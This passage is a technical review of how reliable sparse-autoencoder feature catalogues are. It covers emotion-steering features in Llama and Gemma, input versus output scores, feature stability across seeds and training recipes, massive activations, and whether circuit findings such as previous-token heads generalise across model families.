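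Llama's envy feature, 45199, probably has some evidence of that kind, because the first candidates for the 15 later emotions came from activations on the hand-written scenes. But that evidence consists of the same five scenes that the search used to choose the feature. The label still needs semantic validation on new scenes that show envy without naming it, and on texts where the word appears but nobody is envious, such as a review of a paint called Envy Green. Researchers could also ablate the feature while Llama reads a story and then ask Llama what the character feels.

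The Llama feature also had to be re-tuned before it passed the test in which judges say whether a scene primarily expresses envy. Five judges each rated two texts, and the feature got five or six yes votes out of ten at a strength of 12 and eight at a strength of 16. The craving feature improved in the same way. Presa and Oliveira conclude that researchers should never trust a default strength, which is reasonable advice for steering a model. But when the goal is to test a label, raising the strength until the feature passes gives it an unfair advantage. Choosing the strength on a separate validation set would fix this.

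Strength can also change which label fits a feature. The feature for aesthetic appreciation fits that label at a strength of 8, but at 14 it fits the label "confusion".

The disgust entries are the best reason to doubt that steering reveals what a feature means. None of Llama's ordinary emotion features passed cleanly for disgust. Feature 96419 finally passed, but Presa and Oliveira had already catalogued it as the voice of an AI assistant. Its typical phrase is "As a language model". Gemma's closest equivalent to that feature, 70443, passed for fear. In Llama, a feature for autobiographical writing about the American Midwest passed for adoration.

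Presa and Oliveira infer that these features have several functions. Another explanation is that steering a model strongly in almost any direction gives its writing some mood, and judges choosing from 15 moods will often agree on one. Either way, someone would label feature 96419 "disgust" from the steering results alone, but "AI assistant" from the prompts that activate it alone.

The paper's name for its emotion features, "naming-gates", fits because it describes what they make the model write. The broader claim that the models encode emotions and literary principles as separable features also needs evidence about which inputs activate them.

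The Llama half of the catalogue has a further problem. Llama Scope trained this SAE on the base model, but Presa and Oliveira applied it to the instruction-tuned one. This matters little for steering, because they can test whether a direction changes the output whichever model the SAE was trained on. It matters more for their description of feature 96419 as the one most heavily loaded by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train assistants. Since the SAE was trained on a model without that training, the direction must already have been useful for reconstructing the base model's activations. Later training may have made the feature more active, but testing that would require measuring it in both models on the same prompts.

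### What activates a feature and what it promotes

A feature's encoder weights, which determine what activates it, can relate to different words than its decoder direction does. Gemma's "reputation" feature is one example.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 100 random features from each layer. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens with the highest vocabulary projection scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures whether steering makes the model produce them. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer with the feature. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest and compute

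(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus its value without steering.

Most features score high on at most one of the two measures, input score and output score. Input scores are high in early layers, output scores are high in late layers, and both are low in the middle. For example, a feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it makes the model mention hair in a normal sentence.

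Both of Presa and Oliveira's SAEs are applied to layers near the middle of the model, so a typical feature there probably has little direct effect on particular words. That makes it sensible to search the whole dictionary for exceptions and test them by steering. It also means the emotion features are unusual, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. Keeping only those with a score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of target tokens in a 20-token text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly circular because the output score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens.

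A more independent test uses AxBench, where a language model grades steered text on whether it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. The paper reports that choosing features by output score improves SAE steering by a factor of two to three. The table shows the scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with filtering at an output score of 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
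|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with filtering by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The large improvement is relative to AxBench's published scores. Compared with the researchers' unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also appears to leave out concepts whose feature did badly, while the other methods were scored on every concept. Filtering clearly helps, especially at layer 20, which Presa and Oliveira used in this same model, but asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well.

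*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, finding that across several tasks and steering methods, the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for producing it.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights to study which tokens a feature reads and writes. They find the tokens it writes by vocabulary projection, and the tokens it reads by comparing its encoder weights with the model's input embeddings. They count a projection as coherent if its top tokens are similar in spelling and in meaning and stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. A Llama model given only the top tokens produced largely the same classifications (kappa = 0.83).

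In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features write coherent tokens, with more of them in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share is near zero in the early layers and rises to more than half in the last. The share of features that read coherent tokens starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model.

One reason for the difference is that Gemma uses the same vectors for tokens entering and leaving the model, while Llama uses separate ones. In the SAEs, the average cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is also much lower in Llama than in Gemma 2 9B, where it is about 0.8 in most layers. A label taken from the decoder is therefore a poorer guide to what activates a feature in Llama than in Gemma. At layer 15 of Llama, the encoder weights are unlikely to show what activates a feature either, so researchers have to check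 which texts activate it.

Liu and Deng also ablated features on the prompts that activate them most. Removing a feature with coherent output tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison features, the change was at most 0.13. The effects were smallest at layer 20 in Gemma and layer 16 in Llama, very close to the layers in the emotion catalogue.

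Because these are ablations, they are good evidence that vocabulary projection predicts something about how a model normally works. The size of the contrast is less certain. Liu and Deng matched the comparison features by the length of their decoder directions, but in Gemma Scope these all have length 1, so the matching has no effect. Also, the tested feature was at its peak activation, while the comparison feature may have been barely active.

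A feature with a clear label and a real effect may still change the output differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared the changes in the logits. The changes rarely followed a single direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features tied to operations such as copying, but even their effects usually spread over several directions. A single list of promoted tokens can therefore describe only part of what a feature does.

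### The same writing rule in two families

The "show, don't tell" features have evidence from both activations and steering. In each model, Presa and Oliveira chose the feature whose activation rose most when the model wrote under that instruction instead of freely. They then steered each model with its feature on a new scene about a couple breaking up over dinner. In Gemma, steering with feature 15097 replaced a description of candlelight with the clink of silverware, the hiss of a steamer and an untouched plate of pasta. In Llama, steering with feature 32213 added damp windows and streetlamps.

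Presa and Oliveira conclude that both features produce the same change of style, with sensory detail and no named emotions. The Gemma passage fits that description well, but the Llama passage fits it less well because it mentions "a melancholy veil" and heavy hearts, which state the emotion as much as they suggest it. The evidence is mainly sample passages like these, and readers who don't know which passages came from steering should rate a larger set.

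According to the paper, the two features match in behaviour but not in decoder direction. The claim about direction means little without further explanation because, as with the persona features, the two models have different activation spaces. Here the spaces also differ in size, with 4,096 numbers per vector in Llama and 3,584 in Gemma, so a cosine similarity between the raw directions is undefined.

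Researchers can compare the directions only after fitting a map from one space to the other, using activations from both models on the same texts. The paper mentions Procrustes alignment, which fits a rotation as the map, but its discussion of the two features gives neither the map nor a similarity value. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the features differ, and their similar behaviour is only preliminary evidence that they have the same function.

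Raw steering strengths are also hard to compare between the models. The emotion features needed strengths of 8 to 16 in Llama and mostly 200 to 800 in Gemma, probably because Gemma's activations are much larger. Presa and Oliveira attribute the gap mainly to the SAEs' different decoder lengths, but their steering formula divides by that length, so the added vector has the stated strength as its length in both models. Reporting strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-4o, would make the comparison easier.

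The two emotion catalogues look more or less similar depending on which question the judges answer. The table covers the 15 emotions outside the original 12.

| Question for the judges | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scene primarily express this emotion? (first search) | 15 | 3 |
| Which of these 15 emotions fits best? (wider search) | 15 | 11 |
| Could the scene plausibly evoke this emotion? | 13 | 11 |

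The first row exaggerates the difference. It counts Llama's partial result for disgust (6 of 10 votes) but not Gemma's for craving (7 of 12). The researchers had also used a narrower range of strengths for Gemma. The second row includes the wider search, with more strengths and the first-person voices, so the rise from 3 to 11 does not come from the question alone.

Presa and Oliveira describe the second question as demanding because the target has to beat 14 alternatives. But the list leaves out the original 12 emotions, including some of the closest competitors. A judge who cannot label a sad scene as sadness may well choose empathic pain instead, and may label a scene of horror as fear.

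The paper attributes the remaining gap to Llama naming emotions while Gemma suggests them through scenes. Llama's texts used emotion words 1.89 times as often as Gemma's. The judges also agreed more on Gemma's texts when the question was lenient (kappa = 0.53) than when it was strict (0.28), which would be expected if the emotion was present but not dominant. Gemma's loops of "angry" are a clear exception, since they name the emotion directly.

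The differences between Llama and Gemma may not come from the model family. The Gemma SAE comes from the instruction-tuned model and the Llama SAE from a base model, and the two SAEs enforce sparsity in different ways. Joy, for example, took one feature in Gemma, while the successful recipe in Llama combined a feature for excitement with one for a reverent, grateful voice. This could reflect how the models represent joy, or only how the SAEs split it into features.

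## Retraining the autoencoder on the same model

Presa and Oliveira used one SAE for each model, so some of the differences between their Llama and Gemma catalogues might also have appeared between two SAEs trained on Llama alone. Researchers can check this by retraining the SAE on the same model and data with a different seed, which changes its random starting weights, and seeing whether the catalogue's features reappear. If they don't, failing to find them in another model is little evidence about that model.

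### Matching the features of two SAEs

Two SAEs number their features independently, so researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose two tiny SAEs have three features each, with these invented similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
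| A3 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The simplest method pairs each feature in A with its most similar feature in B. With the usual threshold of 0.7, all three features in A have a match, although A2 and A3 both match B2.

A one-to-one assignment uses every feature once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05. Swapping the partners of A2 and A3 would give 1.93. A3 now has a similarity of only 0.30 with its partner, so two of the three features count as shared. For real SAEs, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment efficiently.

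The choice of method rarely matters in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched features.

A similarity of 0.7 is far too high to be a coincidence, since two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. But 0.7 is a lenient standard for calling two features the same, because about half of each direction's squared length (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) is perpendicular to the other.

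### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025) drew attention to the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that two SAEs shared just 30% of their features. They used a strict criterion, matching features separately by encoder weights and by decoder directions, and counting a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

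Later studies use decoder directions alone and mostly smaller SAEs, and they report higher figures:

| Study | Model | Features in the SAE | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% in one other SAE |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% in one other SAE |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% in an average other SAE |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64% in both of two other SAEs |

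The GPT-2 study is the most thorough. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

A feature with a good label may still be missing from a retrained SAE. In one Pythia SAE, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a poor label about characters inside longer words. Features that recur in more SAEs tend to have better label scores, but many that appear in only one SAE also score well. A researcher who finds no feature for deception in one SAE therefore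 can't conclude that the model has none.

The content of a feature's label is a better guide to its stability. In the GPT-2 study, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. From the labels alone, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy. Stability also distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights, where the share of stable features collapsed. Label scores do not reliably make this distinction.

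### Wider SAEs, more data and other recipes

How reproducible features are depends heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each token. A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for each feature. The standard ReLU SAE, described at the start, uses a penalty on activation size. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on the same layer of GPT-2:

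| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, but it explains less of the variance. Allowing more active features improves a TopK SAE's reconstruction but makes its features less reproducible. In the Pythia 70M study, only 3% of features were stable when 256 could be active at once, partly because most features in that SAE were almost never active.

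Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia that widening the dictionary also lowers the share of features that two SAEs have in common. The number of shared features can still rise, because the dictionary is larger. The 42% in Pythia is about 13,800 features and the 30% in Llama is about 39,000, although the comparison is rough because the models differ.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about width. They propose that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of atomic features, and prove that, under certain conditions, a larger SAE recovers more of them, starting with the most common. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

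This is good evidence for a common core, but 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest SAE, so the result doesn't show that most features in a wide SAE are reproducible. The experiments also used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and the result may not hold for activations on single tokens.

Training on more data makes features more stable across retraining, but only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features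 are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

Some of this agreement may come from the SAEs starting with the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched features have the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started with different weights. If they did start with the same weights, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

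Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers at Google DeepMind that the developers had initialised every SAE in the suite with the same seed. Finding similar features at neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope is therefore weaker evidence than finding them in independently trained SAEs.

Changing the training recipe can also improve agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) study the dot product of a feature's encoder weights e and decoder direction w. If a single feature has to reconstruct a vector αw, with no offsets, its activation is e · αw, so the reconstruction is correct only if e · w = 1. In ordinary SAEs, many features have a dot product near zero, and these features are less likely to have a close match in another SAE. Forcing the product to equal 1 for every feature made SAEs on Gemma 2 2B more similar across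 seeds. At least part of the instability therefore comes from SAE training rather than from the model.

### Predicting stability from one SAE

Few researchers can train 96 SAEs to check a catalogue, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single one. Their best predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each direction. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature is active. Six such statistics together reached 0.87.

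Two checks make it unlikely that crowded features match simply because they have more candidates nearby. When the researchers randomly rotated the second SAE's directions, which preserves the crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding predicted matches no better than chance. Matched features also tended to be active on the same tokens (median correlation 0.90), and this agreement was highest for the most crowded features.

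The prediction still works on other models, though less well. A classifier trained on Pythia 70M scored 0.85 on Pythia 160M and 0.77 on GPT-2. The researchers had to rescale the statistics to GPT-2 to get that result, and without rescaling the score was 0.41, worse than guessing. A researcher with one published TopK SAE could use the method to flag doubtful entries, but it does not replace retraining.

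### The same word in different SAE suites

Changing the seed is a mild test, because the training recipe stays the same. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs from different suites, using features that respond to a single word and its variants. These features are the easiest to compare because it is clear what each should represent. The researchers ablated each feature and measured the change in the model's logit for its word.

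As a control, they ablated other features with a similar average activation from the same SAE. Ablating the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the control features in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for multiple testing. This is strong evidence that single-word features matter in general.

They also measured recovery, the share of features whose word at most doubles its rank number among possible next tokens when the feature is removed. The ranking is read directly from the layer where the feature was removed. High recovery suggests that other features carry the same information. The table shows five of the model and suite combinations. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of tokens.

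| Model | SAE suite | Layers with a significant drop | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |

According to the abstract, features from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK are causally important "on the same base model" where those from Llama Scope are redundant. But the study applied Llama Scope only to Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, not to Gemma, so the high recovery in the last row could come from the model as easily as from the suite. The contrast is also weaker than it sounds, because even with Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, about 70% of words stayed near their old rank.

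The Gemma rows are fairer comparisons. In Gemma 3 1B, recovery is 91% with one suite and 68% with the other, while in Gemma 2 2B the choice of suite makes almost no difference. How much the suite matters therefore depends on the model.

Cho and colleagues ran two further tests on Gemma to find out why. In 627 pairs of features for the same word, the BatchTopK feature had larger effects on later layers than the Gemma Scope feature, which comes from a JumpReLU SAE. In a smaller test, with 142 features at one layer and SAEs that differed only in how they enforced sparsity, the JumpReLU features had larger effects. The method of enforcing sparsity therefore can't explain the first result. They suggest that it comes from differences in training data, width or other parts of the training recipe, but they did not test these separately.

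They reason that if even single-word features behave differently between suites, features for complex ideas probably vary at least as much. This is plausible but untested. Either way, a catalogue that reports ablation results should identify the SAEs they come from.

### Why the most important features may be the least reliable

Researchers with a long list of candidates often rank them by importance, for example by how much the model's predictions worsen when they ablate each feature. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested ten models and found that in seven of them the more important features were less reproducible, contrary to what one would expect. In the five worst affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another SAE, depending on the model, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at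 random.

The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that many models produce in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. They can make a single direction account for more than 90% of the variance in the activations. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction well, but a TopK SAE can do so in many ways.

Suppose the activation is 56 along this main direction and 0 along a perpendicular one, written (56, 0). One feature pointing along the main direction could rebuild it with an activation of 56. So could two features with the directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with an activation of 100:

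100 × (0.28, 0.96) + 100 × (0.28, −0.96) = (56, 0)

The perpendicular parts cancel, so the TopK objective does not favor the single feature as long as the number of active features stays within the limit. Training with another seed might produce a different perpendicular direction, and the similarity between the two runs' features would then be only 0.28², or about 0.08.

The example also shows why such features look important. Removing one of the two features leaves (28, −96), which halves the main component and adds a large error in a direction that previously had no component. Delisle and Tan reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested by removing only the perpendicular part of each top feature. So a feature can be very important to the SAE's reconstruction without representing anything that the model uses.

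A penalty on activation size discourages this solution, because the two features have a total activation of 200, compared with 56 for the single feature. Adding this penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of reproducible features in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the main direction from the activations before training also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Researchers with a finished SAE can get a similar benefit by excluding features partly aligned with that direction from the ranking.

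Massive activations can also inflate explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction. An SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction.

This problem affects some catalogues much more than others. After retraining, 87% of the top 50 features reappeared in Gemma 2 2B and 92% in Gemma 2 9B, higher rates than for the dictionary as a whole. In Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the first token cuts the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%. Ranking features by the difference between two sets of text is probably safer than ranking by ablation, because massive activations depend little on what a text is about. Sinha and colleagues' rule of picking the feature with the highest average activation looks riskier.

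The result is compatible with the GPT-2 study, although the two seem to conflict. In that study, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of features, and removing stable ones did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The features that share the main direction take up many of the top places in the ranking, but they make up only about 1% of an SAE, so they have little effect on averages over the whole dictionary.

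Important features can also be hard to interpret. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and measured each feature's dominance, meaning its average share of an input's total activation. They report that the most dominant features are systematically less interpretable and more likely to have near-duplicates.

An average over all features can hide this. Suppose 95 of 100 features have a clear meaning, but the other five supply 40% of the activation. The SAE scores 95% on an ordinary average but 60% when features are weighted by activation. The real imbalance is smaller but still considerable. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active ones supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input.

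However, dominance measures a feature's activation, not its effect on the output. The abstract describes the dominant features as those "contributing most to model computation", but a feature can be very active and hardly change the output. The finding is a good reason to check the labels of highly active features especially carefully, but it is weaker evidence about features that rank high by ablation or steering.

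### Different features in the same subspace

An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. Two SAEs can divide the same part of the activation space in different ways, just as two maps can use different grids for the same country. Suppose one SAE has three features along the perpendicular axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features in these directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

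These are also perpendicular and of length 1. The highest similarity between any feature in the first SAE and any in the second is 2/3, or about 0.67, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet each set spans the whole three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2 is of this kind. They found that the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features closely fits the unstable features of other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well in another. In a toy dataset, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane and the rest in general positions. SAEs recovered the 80 in general positions almost perfectly, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

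The evidence that instability has a pattern is convincing, but it is less clear how informative the shared subspace is, because it is very large. The unstable features had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of any direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

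This reply justifies claims about the information a catalogue covers, but not its individual entries. If three features for kinds of apology change with the seed but always span the same space, a researcher could reasonably claim that the space carries information about apology, but would have no grounds for listing "formal apology", "casual apology" and "regret" as separate parts of the model.

### Matching directions and matching effects

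Two features that match may still not be interchangeable. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li ablated each feature, separately ablated its match in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the original feature.

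Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the width of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions. Matched features therefore have the same effect across seeds far more often than expected by chance, but many do not.

A formula from the paper helps explain the failures. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the relative squared difference between the two features' contributions is

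1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of their decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible value is 1 − (cρ)², which occurs when r = cρ. For this minimum to be a quarter or less, cρ must be at least √0.75, or about 0.87.

Two features with a direction similarity of 0.7 therefore differ by at least 0.51 at that layer, even if their activations agree perfectly. The later layers could reduce the difference, but Li found that comparing contributions at the edited layer correctly predicted the result for the output in about 99% of pairs. A threshold of 0.7 may be high enough to say that a feature has a related feature in another SAE, but it's too low to expect the same result from ablating each of them. Li's percentages may not hold for language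 models, though the formula applies to any SAE.

### What a catalogue can claim

The best check is to train several SAEs with different seeds and repeat the whole selection on each. Researchers can then report how many of the selected features reappear, whether they are active on the same texts, and whether someone who hasn't seen the first list labels them the same way. The result needs a baseline, because a random list of 100 features from the GPT-2 SAE would contain about 52 stable ones. A catalogue of 100 features with 55 stable entries would therefore be no more reliable than the dictionary it came from.

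If an entry passes, its author can claim that SAEs of this type reliably find the feature in this model. Passing isn't evidence that the label is correct, because a feature for the word "sorry" would probably reappear in every retraining, whatever its label. Semantic validation and repeating the work with another SAE suite are separate tests.

A feature that doesn't reappear after retraining can still be useful. If steering with feature 10 makes GPT-4o malicious, that toxic persona result holds whether or not another SAE would have found the feature. But the claim that the feature is one of GPT-4o's natural units depends on reproducibility, as does any count of the features a model has for emotion, deception or reasoning.

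## What one model family can show about a circuit

Retraining an SAE on the same language model shows whether a feature reappears. A claim about language models in general also requires testing other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines generalization across models using a component far simpler than a feature for deception.

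The component is an attention head, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer of a language model has several. A head gives every token up to the current one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. Such heads are useful in larger circuits, and almost any language model could benefit from them.

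### Five ways for two circuits to be the same

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, like a feature's number in an SAE. Two models can therefore have the same circuit in heads with different numbers, so researchers need some other way to decide whether two circuits are the same. Trott proposes five ways, and the last column shows how far the experiment on previous-token heads tested each.

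| Axis | Two components correspond if they | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | do the same job in the model | Similar attention patterns; effect on predictions not tested |
| Position | are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Limited agreement |
| Development | appear at the same point in training | Strong agreement |
| Relations | interact with other components in the same way | Not tested |
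| Configuration | occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space | Not tested |

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement and the other four as additional evidence. Which of those four matter depends on the purpose. A researcher needs to know where the circuit is to ablate it in a new model, but can ignore the layer numbers when checking whether models solve a problem by the same method.

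### Thirty-six training runs of Pythia

Trott used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has nine public training runs with different random seeds, which makes 36 runs in all. At 16 checkpoints during training, every model read sentences from ten English stories. Each head received a score for each sentence:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens and A(i, j) is the weight the head gives to token j when the model processes token i. If a head's weights on the previous token are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8.

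At every model size, the highest score among the heads rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after the model had seen about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth function of the training step explained 95% of the variance in these maximum scores. The curves of two runs correlated at 0.99 on average when the models were the same size and at 0.95 when they were different sizes.

High correlations are easy to get here because any two curves that start low, rise and stay high will correlate strongly. The timing is better evidence because the fitted curve puts the onset between 512 and 2,000 steps, a window that covers about 1% of the 143,000 training steps.

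The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other consistency.

Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher maximum scores. The higher scores may partly reflect the number of heads, since a larger model has more of them and its best one would tend to score higher even if its heads were no different on average.

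Trott measured where the heads attend and acknowledges that this does not show what they contribute to the model's predictions. Testing their contribution would require ablating them.

All 36 runs also belong to one family, with the same training data and basic design. Each model was trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step (300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps). The experiment therefore can't show whether previous-token heads need 2 billion tokens or 1,000 weight updates to appear. A family trained with a different number of tokens per step could separate these explanations.

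Trott chose this narrow group, reasoning that if findings did not generalise between near-identical models, they were unlikely to generalise further.

### Why more sizes and seeds do not help

The limitation is easier to see if we write each measurement, such as the step at which the heads appear, as a sum:

y = μ + F + M + ε

The general effect μ is the same for all language models. F is the family effect, which all Pythia models share, M is the effect of the particular model, and ε is noise, including differences between seeds. Suppose the average onset in Pythia is 1,000 steps. The general effect could be 1,000 steps with a Pythia family effect of zero, or 4,000 steps with a family effect of −3,000. Both predict the same data, because every Pythia run includes both terms. Testing more sizes gives a better estimate of the model effects, and testing more seeds averages out the noise, but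 neither of these separates μ from F, and testing more layers doesn't either.

With f families, m models per family and s seeds per model, the variance of the average as an estimate of μ is

σ_F²/f + σ_M²/(fm) + σ_ε²/(fms)

where the three σ's are the standard deviations of the family effects, the model effects and the noise. As an invented example, let these be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Four sizes of one family with nine seeds each give a variance of 0.09 + 0.0025 + 0.0003, so the standard error is about 0.30. Four models from four families, with one run each, have a standard error of about 0.17. These four runs are more informative about language models in general than the 36.

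Treating the 36 runs as independent, a mistake called pseudoreplication, would give a standard error of about 0.02, which is more than ten times too small.

The family effect could still be zero, and there can be good reasons outside the data to expect it to be small. Trott suggests that a mechanism is more likely to generalise if its function concerns the units the model works with, such as tokens, rather than an abstract human concept. This describes previous-token heads well but not features for envy or deception, so the case for extrapolating from one family is weaker for most feature catalogues than for these heads.

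### What several families could show

Suppose that a share p of all model families has some circuit, and researchers draw n families at random. The probability that all n have the circuit is pⁿ. If all n do have it, the 95% lower bound on p is the value for which pⁿ = 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Families tested, all with the circuit | 95% lower bound on the share of families that have it |
|---|---|
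| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Finding a circuit in one model family is therefore compatible with only one family in 20 having it. Finding it in both of two families, the number in the main study of reasoning features, would raise the lower bound on that share to 22%.

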